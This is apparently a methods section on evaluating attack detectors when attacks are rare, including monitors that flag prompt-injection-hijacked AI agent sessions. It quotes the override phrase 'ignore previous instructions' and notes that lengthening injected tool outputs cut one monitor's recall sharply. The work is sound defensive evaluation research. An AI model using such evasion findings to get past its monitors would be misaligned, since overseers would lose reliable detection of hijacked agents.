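An operator who faces 1% attacks can't rely on the precision from a test with 50% attacks. But if the test also gives recall (TPR) and the false-positive rate (FPR), the operator can put them into the formula for precision with the attack share π expected in use. The same three numbers give the workload:

alerts per 1,000 units = 1,000 × (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

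false alerts per true alert = (1 − π)·FPR / (π·TPR)

Few operators know π exactly, so it is best to calculate precision and both of these figures over a range of shares. For detectors A (TPR 0.90, FPR 0.05) and B (0.60, 0.005) they come to:

| Attack share | A: precision | A: alerts per 1,000 | A: false per true | B: precision | B: alerts per 1,000 | B: false per true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
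| 10% | 0.667 | 135 | 0.5 | 0.930 | 65 | 0.1 |
| 2% | 0.269 | 67 | 2.7 | 0.710 | 17 | 0.4 |
| 1% | 0.154 | 59 | 5.5 | 0.548 | 11 | 0.8 |
| 0.1% | 0.018 | 51 | 55.5 | 0.107 | 6 | 8.3 |

A produces at least about 50 alerts per 1,000 units, even when attacks are rare, because it flags 5% of clean units. If staff can check only 20 alerts per 1,000 units, A is unusable at every attack share, while B is manageable at attack shares of 2% or less.

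F1 is calculated from the restated precision and the unchanged recall. When 1% of inputs are attacked, F1 is 0.26 for A and 0.57 for B, although A had the higher F1 in the test, where 10% of inputs were attacked.

### Correcting the counts

Some papers publish counts of true and false positives instead of rates. Brabec and Machlica (2018), in *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*, give a formula that corrects the counts directly:

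adjusted precision = a·TP / (a·TP + b·FP)

Here a is the attack share in use divided by the attack share in the test, and b is the same ratio for the clean shares. In the test of 1,000 units with 10% attacks, detector A had 90 true positives and 45 false positives. If 1% of units are attacked in use, a is 0.1 and b is 1.1. Multiplying the true positives by a and the false positives by b gives 9 and 49.5, so precision is 0.154, as in the table.

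The correction matters because people who build test sets for rare events often keep every positive example and discard most of the negative ones. Brabec and Machlica accept this for training data, but warn that doing it to test data inflates precision and F1. Testing with the real mix is often impractical. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the test set would need about 10,000 labelled healthy people for each sick one. Brabec and Machlica therefore suggest plotting adjusted precision against the share of positives, preferably on a logarithmic scale, so that readers can find the precision for their own case.

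Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, arrive at an equivalent formula, which leaves the true positives alone and multiplies the false positives by

π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

where π is the share in the test and π₀ is a reference share that the user chooses. For detector A, going from 10% to 1% gives a factor of 11. The 45 false positives count as 495, and precision is again 0.154. They call the result calibrated precision, and they calculate F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve from it in the same way. ("Calibrated" here refers only to the attack share, not to whether a detector's scores are accurate probabilities.)

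An older method changes the share of positive examples by discarding test examples at random, then calculates the ordinary score. Siblini and colleagues compared this method with the formula on credit card transactions, of which 0.17% were fraudulent. The formula gave almost the same area under the precision-recall curve as the average of 1,000 random samples, without any sampling.

A fixed reference share also helps an operator interpret changes in a score over time. If precision falls but calibrated precision stays the same, attacks have probably become rarer. If both fall, the detector is separating attacks from clean inputs less well, and may need a new threshold or new training. For monitoring, the researchers suggest a realistic π₀, such as the historical average. For a contract that guarantees a level of performance, they suggest that both parties agree on π₀ in advance, because the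 share of fraud can vary greatly from day to day.

### When the rates carry over

All these formulas assume that only the share of attacked inputs changes between the test and use. Tasche (2016), in *Does quantification without adjustments work?*, uses the statistical name for this, prior probability shift, and lists several other ways new data can differ from training data.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, checked the arithmetic against real events. Their detector scanned the price of stock-index futures for sudden moves and treated each one as a sign of an economic announcement. Official calendars showed which announcements had taken place. They ran the detector on three sets of candidate dates. When 100%, 82% and 10.5% of the dates had an announcement, precision was 1.00, 0.91 and 0.18, respectively.

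Averaging the first two figures to predict the third would have given 0.955, more than five times the true value. The precision formula gave 0.177, which was close partly because Huang and colleagues used the recall measured on the third set itself. With the recall from the first set, 0.90, the formula would have given 0.23, still far closer than 0.955. The researchers had to calculate the FPR separately because the first set had no dates without an announcement, so it gave no information about false alarms. A test made up almost entirely of attacks likewise gives little information about false alarms.

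A detector's rates can also change while the share of attacks stays the same. Arp and colleagues trained and tested malware detectors on 10,000 harmless Android apps and 1,000 malicious ones. When the harmless apps came from Google Play and the malicious ones from Chinese app stores, a detector called OPSEQS had a recall of 0.883 and a precision of 0.822. When all the apps came from Google Play, its recall fell to 0.734 and its precision to 0.713. The recall of a second detector, DREBIN, fell from 0.964 to 0.846. Correcting for the attack share would not have predicted either drop. One of DREBIN's five strongest signs of a harmless app was a Google Play web address, which suggests that it had partly learned to tell the stores apart.

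Arp and colleagues found unrepresentative data, at least in part, in 90% of the papers they reviewed, compared with 10% for the full base-rate fallacy. In their survey of authors, 46% thought the fallacy was easy to avoid. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a later audit of security research involving language models, found data leakage in more than 20% of papers. When test data leaks into training, recall and the FPR both look better than they are, and restating them for another attack rate does not correct the error.

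An operator can check part of the assumption with ordinary traffic. When attacks are rare, nearly all inputs are clean, so the operator can measure the FPR by taking a random sample and inspecting the flagged inputs by hand. The operator can also check the overall flagged rate, which must lie between the FPR and the TPR if only the attack share has changed. If A flags only 3% of traffic, no attack share can explain that rate, so the detector must be behaving differently than it did in the test.

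Recall is harder to check because it requires known attacks from where the detector is used. An operator can plant some, but planted attacks show only whether the detector catches attacks of that kind. Real attackers may also change their methods once a detector is in place.

### Hijacked agents at a 2% attack rate

In their audit, Abbasi and colleagues found no evaluation that varied the attack share. They tested several detectors and restated the results for shares from 1% to 10%. In their scenario, an analyst reviews finished agent sessions to find those that a prompt injection has hijacked. The main test pool comes from the AgentDrift collection and is nearly balanced, with 831 attacked sessions and 825 clean ones.

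The behavioural detector uses ten features of a session, such as its length and the number of different tools the agent used. The combined detector also uses how often the agent called each tool, and the sequence detector uses the order of the calls. The text detector uses the frequencies of words and word pairs in the whole record. AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, uses a language model to judge whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal the user didn't set, and flags a session if any action does. The researchers ran it with Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

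The column for precision in the test pool follows from the published rates and the class sizes.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | FPR | Precision in test pool | Precision at 2% | Alerts per 1,000 at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.284 | 0.74 | 0.054 | 294 |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.771 | 0.192 | 0.80 | 0.076 | 203 |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.682 | 0.045 | 0.94 | 0.238 | 58 |
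| AlignmentCheck, Llama | 0.856 | 0.847 | 0.221 | 0.79 | 0.073 | 233 |
| AlignmentCheck, Claude | 0.817 | 0.874 | 0.313 | 0.74 | 0.054 | 324 |
| Text | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0.000 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 15 |

In the balanced pool, four in five of the combined detector's alerts are true. At a 2% attack rate, it would flag 203 of every 1,000 sessions, but only about 15 of those would be hijacked, a ratio of 12.2 false alerts to every true one. At a 0.1% attack rate, only 0.4% of its alerts would be true.

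The contrast is sharper on AgentDojo, a second benchmark with recorded runs of several commercial models. After filtering, the pool had 2,294 hijacked sessions and only 392 clean ones, so 85% were attacks. With Llama, AlignmentCheck flagged 90.0% of the hijacked sessions and 17.3% of the clean ones. Its precision is 0.97 in that pool but would be 0.096 at a 2% attack rate. With Claude, it flagged 88.3% of the hijacked sessions and 3.8% of the clean ones, for a precision of 0.32 at a 2% attack rate. That is much better, but it depends on only about 15 false alarms, and the same version's precision was only 0.054 on AgentDrift.

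Only the text detector has a precision above one half at a 2% attack rate, and that result is doubtful because AgentDrift is synthetic and each category of session in it has its own verbal template. For example, the token "2026" appears in 74% of the ordinary clean training sessions but in under 5% of the attacked ones. A detector can use such differences to separate the categories almost perfectly without recognizing a hijacked agent. When Abbasi and colleagues applied the detector to AgentDojo without retraining it, its AUROC was 0.520, about the same as guessing, and it flagged nothing at its original threshold.

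The combined detector also failed to transfer to AgentDojo, where it flagged 22.5% of hijacked sessions and 22.4% of clean ones. Because these rates are almost equal, an alert provides almost no information about whether a session was hijacked, and precision roughly equals the attack share, whatever that share is. The restated figure of 0.076 therefore holds only for sessions like those in AgentDrift.

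Even on AgentDrift, small changes greatly altered the rates. Hiding all the tool names, to imitate an agent with unfamiliar tools, raised the combined detector's FPR from 0.192 to 0.657. At that FPR, precision at a 2% attack rate can't exceed about 0.03, even with perfect recall. Attackers can also lower recall. The detector relies partly on the length of tool outputs, and when the researchers added 1,200 characters to each injected output, recall fell from 0.771 to 0.033. They didn't check whether the longer injections would still have worked on the agent.

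### The mix of clean inputs

A single FPR is an average over different kinds of clean input. Some are hard negatives, which resemble attacks without being attacks. If they make up a fraction h of the clean inputs, then

FPR = h·FPR(hard) + (1 − h)·FPR(ordinary)

In the AgentDrift test, the combined detector flagged 38.7% of hard negatives and 11.8% of ordinary clean sessions. Recall and the 2% attack share stay the same in each row here:

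| Hard negatives among clean sessions | FPR | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.118 | 0.117 |
| 5% | 0.131 | 0.107 |
| 27% (the test pool) | 0.192 | 0.076 |
| 100% | 0.387 | 0.039 |

Changing only the clean sessions can therefore change precision by a factor of three. Doubling the attack share from 2% to 4% would raise it less, from 0.076 to 0.14. An evaluator who restates precision for a new attack share also has to state which clean inputs the figure assumes. Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting a separate FPR for each kind of clean input.

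The same issue affects detectors that label single prompts. Shire and Kim restated precision not only for their DeBERTa detector, with its F1 of 0.988, but also for a smaller model, DistilBERT, whose F1 was 0.983:

| Share of injections | DeBERTa precision | DistilBERT precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.893 | 0.813 |
| 1% | 0.431 | 0.284 |
| 0.1% | 0.070 | 0.038 |

The two F1 scores differ by only half a percentage point, but when 1% of inputs are injections, DistilBERT raises 2.5 false alarms for each true one, compared with 1.3 for DeBERTa. The F1 scores are close because about half of the inputs in the original test were attacks, so false positives had little effect on F1.

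DeBERTa's false positive rate (FPR) was 0.012 in the ordinary test but 0.314 on the harmless security prompts from public collections. If such prompts made up 5% of clean traffic, the overall FPR would more than double, and precision when 1% of inputs are injections would fall from 0.431 to about 0.25.

Hard negatives that researchers write themselves are a poor substitute for real ones. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless prompts with security language to DeBERTa's training data. The FPR fell from 0.481 to 0.001 on similar prompts that they had written themselves, but only from 0.314 to 0.310 on prompts from public collections. A developer who tested the retrained detector only on self-written prompts would have wrongly concluded that it rarely flags harmless prompts with security language.

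### Estimating an unknown attack share

Operators rarely know how many of their inputs are attacks, but they do know how many the detector flags. Under a pure share shift,

flagged rate = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR

and solving for the attack share gives

π = (flagged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If detector A flags 6% of inputs, the estimated share of attacked inputs is (0.06 − 0.05)/0.85, or 1.2%. Using the raw flagged rate instead, which researchers call "Classify & Count", would overstate the share fivefold. Tasche examined a proposal to make Classify & Count work without correction by training classifiers specially for it. He found that this can work if the share in the new data is nearly the same as in the training data, so it is of little use for tracking a share that changes.

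The corrected estimate is very sensitive to the FPR. If A's true FPR in use is 0.055 instead of 0.050, the same flagged rate implies half the attack share (0.6%) and half the precision (0.09 instead of 0.18). This happens because most flagged inputs are clean when the attack share is low, so the estimate depends on a small difference between two much larger numbers, the flagged rate and the FPR.

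A stricter threshold reduces the problem. When 1.2% of inputs are attacks, as before, detector B flags about 1.2% of inputs. If its FPR is also a tenth higher than expected, at 0.0055, the estimated attack rate falls only to 1.1%. When A and B are two thresholds of one detector, the operator can also compare their estimates. If the estimates clearly disagree, at least one of the assumed rates is wrong.

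Reviewing a random sample of alerts gives an estimate of the attack share without using the FPR. If 18% of A's sampled alerts are real attacks, the attack share is the flagged rate times precision, divided by recall: 0.06 × 0.18 / 0.90 = 1.2%, the same as before. This method needs reviewers who can recognize an attack, and it still depends on recall. If recall is unknown, the flagged rate times precision gives a lower bound, here 1.1%.

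### Attack rates measured on real inputs

The 2% rate in the study of hijacked agents is an assumption. Abbasi and colleagues chose the range from 1% to 10% to represent successful hijacks, and the number of available sessions set the lower end. Measurements of real prompt injections that two groups published in 2026 differ by a factor of about a thousand.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 resumes collected by the recruitment-software company hireEZ. About 1% contained text that a language model would read but that the applicant had hidden from human readers, for example in white letters or tiny type. The share rose sharply in 2024 and has since declined slightly, but the number of such resumes is still growing because companies are receiving more applications.

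More than 90% of the hidden passages contained only information, such as extra skills, and no instruction to the model. If only passages with instructions count as attacks, the attack rate is below 0.1%. A detector with A's rates would then raise more than 55 false alerts per true one, compared with 5.5 if all hidden passages count.

The 1% figure itself comes from detectors, which look for invisible text and use language models to judge whether it is deliberate. Zhang and colleagues manually checked a small sample and found that the detectors had high precision, so most of the hits are probably real. Any injections the detectors missed would make the true share higher.

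Injections are far rarer on the open web. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion pages from an October 2025 web archive for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They checked the matches partly by hand and partly by grouping similar cases, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about 8 in a million. These pages belonged to 285 of 24.8 million hosts.

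At such a rate, even a very low FPR can leave most alerts false. The search phrases matched 20,350 pages, of which 10,674 contained no injection, so more than half of the flagged pages were false alarms even though the FPR was about 9 in a million. At the same rate, Detector A would raise about 6,900 false alerts for each true one.

The web figure is a lower bound, because a search for known phrases misses injections that are worded differently. But many of the injections weren't meant to harm a user, and some were meant to protect a site's content or identify AI crawlers. Few would have worked. In 5,200 trials with 13 language models, Khodayari and colleagues found that the models followed at most 8% of the instructions when given a page as plain text, and about 1% or less when the page kept its structure.

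An operator has to convert a page-level rate to a rate per detection unit before applying it to an agent. If an agent reads 50 randomly chosen pages per session, about one session in 2,500 (0.04%) will include an injection. Even if every injection succeeded, the combined detector's precision would be about 0.002. The web average is only a starting estimate, because real agents don't choose pages at random and an attacker who targets a particular company's agent could produce a much higher rate.

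For a forecast before deployment, Siblini and colleagues recommend using the lowest share of attacks the operator considers plausible, because that gives the lowest precision. The highest plausible share gives the most missed attacks. Out of every 10,000 inputs, Detector A misses one attack when 0.1% of inputs are attacks and 100 when 10% are.

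## Setting the threshold and the size of the test

Recall (TPR) and the false-positive rate (FPR) both depend on the detector's threshold, so evaluators should fix the threshold before they look at the test data. If they try many thresholds on the test set and keep the best one, the measured performance will include any advantage that threshold had by chance, which won't carry over to new data.

If an evaluator picks a new threshold for each attack share, recall and the FPR also change with the share, and the evaluator can't tell whether the share or the threshold caused a change in the results. Even a small change in the threshold can have a large effect on recall. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a language model to produce content it would normally refuse. On one of their models, a detector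 called MTK caught 11.4% of one family of attacks at an FPR of 0.054 and all of them at an FPR of 0.076.

Choosing a threshold using the test labels can still show the best that a detector could do. Shire and Kim tried every threshold from 0 to 1 on their three trained detectors. No threshold gave any of them an F1 of at least 0.95 together with an FPR of at most 0.10 on the harmless security prompts from public collections, so tuning the threshold can't fix that weakness.

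### Four rules compared

Suppose a detector's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for clean units and on 3 for attacked ones. Here are the thresholds that four common rules would choose at three attack shares:

| Rule | π = 50% | π = 10% | π = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of 80% on known attacks | 2.16 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| FPR of 1% on clean units | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
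| Best F1 | 1.46 | 2.11 | 2.77 |
| Lowest expected cost, if a miss costs as much as 50 false alarms | 0.20 | 0.93 | 1.73 |

Setting a threshold for a target recall requires only attacked examples, and setting one for a target FPR requires only clean examples, so neither threshold depends on the fraction of inputs that are attacked, although the other two thresholds do.

A recall target puts no limit on false alarms. Abbasi and colleagues set each trained detector to flag 80% of the attacked training sessions, and the FPRs in the test ran from 0 to 0.284. A detector may also miss the recall target on new data, as the sequence detector did when it caught only 68.2% of the attacked test sessions. The researchers also trained this detector on all but one domain, such as banking or email, and tested it on the domain left out. Its threshold failed in all five domains, and whether it was too strict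 or too loose varied with the random seed used in training.

An FPR target suits an operator who can handle only a limited number of alarms, and it is the best choice for an experiment on attack frequency because it doesn't depend on attacks. The usual method is to score a sample of clean units and set the threshold so that, for example, 5% of them score above it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this method 1,000 times. The true FPR exceeded the target in about half of the runs, because a sample is as likely to contain too few high scores as too many.

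Their remedy is to choose a stricter threshold, using the binomial distribution to work out how strict. Let n be the number of clean calibration units, α the target FPR and δ the acceptable chance of exceeding it. If the threshold sits just above the k-th lowest clean score, the chance of exceeding the target is at most

v(k) = Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j)·(1 − α)^j·α^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j units from n. The evaluator takes the smallest k for which v(k) is no more than δ. With 200 clean units and both α and δ at 5%, k is 196, so only 4 of the 200 may score above the threshold, compared with 10 under the usual method. The units must be independent, and the detector must not have trained on them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, still use the procedure.

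Such a margin doesn't help if the calibration units come from the wrong source. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On prompts from real users, MTK's FPR was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model it was protecting. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could explain an FPR of up to about 9%, but not 11.6% or more. Thresholds set on samples of 200 real-user prompts gave lower FPRs, which also suggests that the source of the prompts was the problem.

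The loose threshold had also inflated MTK's recall. When the researchers reset the threshold using real-user prompts, the FPR for Llama 2 fell to 5.4%, but average recall over twelve attack families dropped from 0.965 to 0.570.

### Why the best threshold for F1 depends on the attack share

F1 equals twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of the flagged units and the attacked units. Flagging one more unit, which has probability p of being attacked, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1.

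The best rule is therefore to flag every unit whose probability of being an attack is at least half the best attainable F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved this for calibrated probabilities, meaning that of the units given a probability of 0.3, 30% really are attacks. They also proved a version for other scores. It flags a score s when

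π·p(s | attacked) / ((1 − π)·p(s | clean)) ≥ F1 / (2 − F1)

where p(s | attacked) and p(s | clean) are the densities of that score among attacked and clean units, and F1 is the best attainable value. The attack share appears on the left and also affects the best F1 on the right.

The next table shows how the normally distributed detector performs when 1% of units are attacked, after it is tuned for F1 on validation sets with different attack shares.

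| Attacks in validation set | Threshold | Recall | FPR | F1 in validation | F1 in use | Alerts per 1,000 in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.46 | 0.94 | 0.073 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 81 |
| 10% | 2.11 | 0.81 | 0.017 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 25 |
| 1% | 2.77 | 0.59 | 0.003 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 9 |

The detector tuned on the balanced set raises nine times as many alerts as the one tuned on a realistic mix. A unit exactly at the first detector's threshold had a 47% chance of being an attack in the balanced set, but has only a 0.9% chance in use. An evaluator who wants to maximize F1 should therefore weight the validation units to match the attack share expected in use.

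The expected-cost rule flags a unit when p times the cost of a miss exceeds (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm, where p is the probability that the unit is attacked. If a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the cut-off is a probability of 1/51, or about 2%. Lipton and colleagues point out that this cut-off depends only on the costs, whereas the cut-off that maximizes F1 depends on how well the detector does on all the other units. The probabilities must still be correct for the share of units that are attacked when the detector is in use.

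If a detector's scores carry no information, the threshold that maximizes F1 flags everything. Lipton and colleagues found this problem in a system that tagged biomedical articles with 26,853 possible terms. Each term had its own threshold, chosen to maximize the average F1 over all terms. For some rare terms that the system couldn't recognize, including "Platypus", the thresholds were so low that the system applied those terms to more than a third of the articles. An evaluator who tunes a threshold for each type of attack and averages the F1 scores could likewise get very low thresholds for attacks that the detector can't recognize.

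It is also hard to tune a threshold for F1 on a sample when attacks are rare. Lipton and colleagues simulated a useless detector with a million validation units per run. The correct choice was always to flag everything, but when the share of attacks was low, the tuned threshold tended to flag only a small fraction. If a few attacks happen to get the highest scores, a threshold that flags little else can have a higher F1 on the sample than the correct threshold.

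Thresholds can also be unstable when they are chosen on a large, balanced set. Shire and Kim trained their DeBERTa detector five times, changing only the random seed, and each time chose the threshold with the best F1 on 3,989 validation prompts, 51% of them attacks. The five thresholds were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904. Test F1 varied little between seeds (standard deviation 0.001), because F1 is nearly flat over a wide range of thresholds. The best threshold for one training run therefore doesn't predict the best one for the next, even when both runs have the same F1.

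The choice of threshold can still matter when the F1 curve is flat. Even if F1 scores are nearly equal on a balanced set, precision can differ greatly when attacks are rare, as the comparison of DeBERTa and DistilBERT showed.

### How many clean units a test needs

A detector that raises no false alarms in a test may still have an FPR above zero. If its true FPR is p, the chance of no false alarms in n independent clean units is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when n·p is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the FPR is therefore about 3/n.

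In intrusion detection, Brabec and Machlica consider an FPR relevant only if it is at most 1 in 10,000, because attacks are so rare and false alarms so burdensome. To show that a detector's FPR is that low, a test needs about 30,000 clean units without a single false alarm. One false alarm raises the upper bound on the FPR to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of clean units, so the test would then need about 47,000 units. Two false alarms raise the bound to about 6.3/n.

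Even 30,000 clean units is a bare minimum for the test. With that many, a detector whose FPR is exactly 1 in 10,000 would raise three false alarms on average, and would raise none only 5% of the time. A detector with an FPR of 1 in 100,000 would raise none 74% of the time. Setting the threshold takes a similar number of clean units, which have to be separate from those in the test. Tong and colleagues' procedure needs at least log δ / log(1 − α), which is 59 for a target α of 5% but about 30,000 for a target of 1 in 10,000.

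Abbasi and colleagues tested a text detector on 825 clean sessions, and it flagged none of them. By the 3/n rule, its FPR could be as high as 0.0036. They used a slightly more cautious bound and concluded that the detector's precision is at least 0.771 when 2% of sessions are attacked. At an attack share of 0.1%, a recall of 0.763 and an FPR of 0.0036 give a precision of only 0.17. The test is therefore consistent with any proportion of false alarms from zero to about five in six at that share. To show that at least half of its alarms would be true, the detector would have to flag none of about 3,900 clean sessions.

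When a detector does raise false alarms, their number determines how precisely a test measures the FPR. With k independent false alarms, the 95% margin of error is roughly 2/√k times the estimate, which is about 50% of the estimate for 15 false alarms and 20% for 100. One version of AlignmentCheck raised about 15 false alarms on AgentDojo, and the 95% interval for its precision at a 2% attack share is 0.203 to 0.591.

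Estimating recall takes fewer units. With 100 attacked units and a recall of 0.90, the margin of error is about 0.06, or 7% of the estimate. An evaluator who will recalculate precision for rare attacks should therefore spend most of the effort collecting clean units, unless they want recall for each type of attack, which requires a separate sample of each type.

### Observations from the same episode

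These calculations count independent units, but observations from one episode tend to resemble each other. If an unusual but harmless task confuses a detector, it may flag dozens of observations in a row. A common approximation for the number of independent observations that a sample is worth is

N / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

where N is the total number of observations, m is the number per episode and ρ is the correlation between false alarms on two observations from the same episode. Suppose a test has 300 clean episodes of 100 observations each, and ρ is 0.1. The 30,000 observations are then worth only about 2,750, and zero false alarms support an FPR of about 0.0011 instead of 0.0001.

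Evaluators can allow for this by resampling whole episodes. They draw as many episodes as the test contains, at random and with replacement, and keep all the observations from each one. They then recalculate the scores and repeat the process, typically 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the recalculated scores is the confidence interval. Drawing attacked and clean episodes separately keeps the share of attacked episodes constant.

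Resampling fails when there are no false alarms, because every resample then has none either. A safe alternative is to apply the 3/n rule to the number of episodes. If none of 300 clean episodes contains a false alarm, the rule gives an upper bound of about 1% on the share of clean episodes that would contain one. If the episodes are equally long, the same bound holds for the FPR on single observations.

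Episodes can also be related. The 2,686 AgentDojo runs that Abbasi and colleagues used cover only 117 different user tasks, so they resampled tasks instead of runs. Tehabsim and colleagues noticed that the prompts in one published family of attacks all contained the same harmful request and differed mainly in the text added after it. Those prompts alone couldn't show whether a detector's recall would be similar for other requests. They built a second set with 850 different requests, and MTK's recall on Llama 2 was nearly the same, at 0.112 on the new set and 0.114 on the old one.

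### Keeping every attack in the test

An evaluator who has a balanced pool and wants results for a 2% attack share can either discard most of the attacks or keep every unit and weight the two classes, as in the formulas for adjusted precision. Both methods estimate the same value, but discarding attacks wastes data. With 825 clean sessions, an evaluator who discards attacks to reach a 2% share would keep only about 17 of the 831 attacked sessions.

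Abbasi and colleagues discarded attacks in an early version of their study and later used weighting instead. With discarding, the confidence interval for the combined detector's average precision at a 2% share of attacks was 2.46 times as wide as with weighting. Narrowing an interval that much by collecting more data would take about six times as many units. Brabec and Machlica also advise against discarding examples of the rare class in most cases.

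Weighting doesn't make up for a shortage of clean sessions. At a 2% attack share, each false alarm on a clean session counts about 49 times as much as each true alarm, so a few clean sessions can determine the result.

### An experiment that separates share, density and timing

To find out why a detector scores better when attacks are more frequent, a tester has to change one thing at a time. Abbasi and colleagues did this for a different question, whether detectors depend on knowing an agent's tools. Testing on a new domain would have changed the tasks as well as the tools, so they kept the same test sessions and hid a growing share of the tool names. The sequence detector's AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.674, while the behavioural detector's stayed at 0.830 because it doesn't use tool names.

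To test the effect of attack frequency, the tester uses one set of clean episodes and one threshold, chosen to meet a target false positive rate (FPR) on other clean episodes. The attacked episodes use the same tasks and starting conditions as the clean ones, and every alteration has the same strength. The tester alters an exact number of observations in each attacked episode, so that every episode labelled as attacked contains an alteration.

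The experiment then has three parts:

1. Vary the attack share π and keep the density f fixed, by changing the proportion of attacked episodes. Weighting can do this without any new runs if the detector judges each episode separately. A real mixture is necessary if the detector adapts to recent inputs.
2. Vary f and keep π fixed, by altering more observations in each attacked episode.
3. Keep both fixed and change the timing, by placing the same number of alterations at random in one condition and in a single burst in the other.

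If the detector labels single observations, raising f alone also raises π. The tester can keep π constant by attacking fewer episodes. For example, π is 2% whether the tester alters 5% of the observations in 40% of the episodes or 20% of the observations in 10% of the episodes.

Each possible cause of a higher score predicts a different pattern:

| Cause | Change that reveals it | Recall | FPR on clean episodes |
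|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic of the attack share | Raise π | Same | Same |
| A threshold re-tuned for F1 at each share | Raise π | Rises | Rises |
| More evidence in each attacked episode | Raise f | Rises | Same |
| Evidence pooled over short stretches | Cluster the alterations | Rises | Same |

The timing of an attack can have a large effect on recall. Suppose an attacker alters 50 of the 1,000 observations in an episode, and each alteration raises an observation's score by one standard deviation. One detector averages the scores in windows of 100 observations and flags the episode if any window's average exceeds a threshold, set so that 5% of clean episodes are flagged. Its recall is 0.18 if the alterations are spread evenly, 0.99 if they form one burst inside a single window, and 0.73 if the burst is split equally between two windows. A detector that averages the whole episode, with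 the same false-alarm rate, has a recall of 0.47 in all three cases.

A burst can also disturb the agent more than scattered alterations do, so the tester should record a separate false positive rate (FPR) for the untouched observations in attacked episodes. The tester should also add a condition in which the attacker chooses when to attack, at the same attack density.

The results table needs one row for each condition. The values here come from the averaging formula, with n = 100, δ = σ and an FPR of 5%:

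| Condition | π | f | Timing | Recall | FPR | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10% | 10% | Random | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Higher share | 50% | 10% | Random | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Higher density | 10% | 30% | Random | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Both higher | 50% | 30% | Random | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| One burst | 10% | 10% | Clustered | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

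A real table should also give the number of attacked and clean episodes in each row and a confidence interval for each rate.

Raising the share and density together would increase F1 from 0.30 to 0.93. Most of that increase comes from better detection, but there is no single correct way to divide it, because raising the share adds 0.10 to F1 at the lower density and 0.16 at the higher one. Testers should therefore report results for all four combinations of share and density, and judge detection by recall and the FPR, which don't depend on the share.

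Small effects take many episodes to confirm. A tester needs about 900 attacked episodes in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in recall from 0.80 to 0.85 at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same tasks in every condition usually reduces that number, because differences between tasks largely cancel out.

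## Comparing detectors tested at different attack shares

Readers can't use F1 or average precision to compare detectors tested at different attack shares. Detector A has an F1 of 0.92 in a test with 50% attacks and 0.26 in one with 1%, although its recall (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) are the same in both. Suppose one paper reports A's 0.92 and another reports that detector B scored 0.57 in a test with 1% attacks. A would have scored less than half as much as B in the second paper's test, even though the published scores make A look far better.

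Restating both results for the same attack share, for example with calibrated F1, removes this distortion. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) use calibrated F1 to match features inside a language model with topic labels, because some labels are much more common than others. They settled on a reference share of 0.1% and found their results particularly sensitive to this choice. This isn't surprising, because changing the share can change which of two candidates scores higher.

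### Where the ranking of A and B flips

At any given attack share, precision depends only on the ratio TPR/FPR. The ratio is 120 for B and 18 for A, so B has the higher precision at every share.

F1 is less stable. Rearranging its formula shows that it puts detectors in order of

TPR / (FPR + r), where r = π/(1 − π)

The extra term r is the odds that a unit is attacked. When attacks are rare, r is close to zero and F1 gives the same ranking as precision. When nearly every unit is attacked, r is so large that the FPR hardly matters and F1 gives the same ranking as recall. Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2025) derive both limits in *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?*

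A and B have the same F1 when

0.90 / (0.05 + r) = 0.60 / (0.005 + r)

which gives r = 0.0255/0.30 = 0.085, or an attack share of 7.8%. Above that share A has the higher F1, and below it B does.

Detector A's accuracy is 0.30 higher than the other detector's on attacked units and 0.045 lower on clean ones. Their overall accuracies are equal when 0.30·π = 0.045·(1 − π), which gives an attack share π of 13.0%.

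| Attack share | Higher precision | Higher F1 | Higher accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 7.8% | B | B | B |
| 7.8% to 13.0% | B | A | B |
| Above 13.0% | B | A | A |

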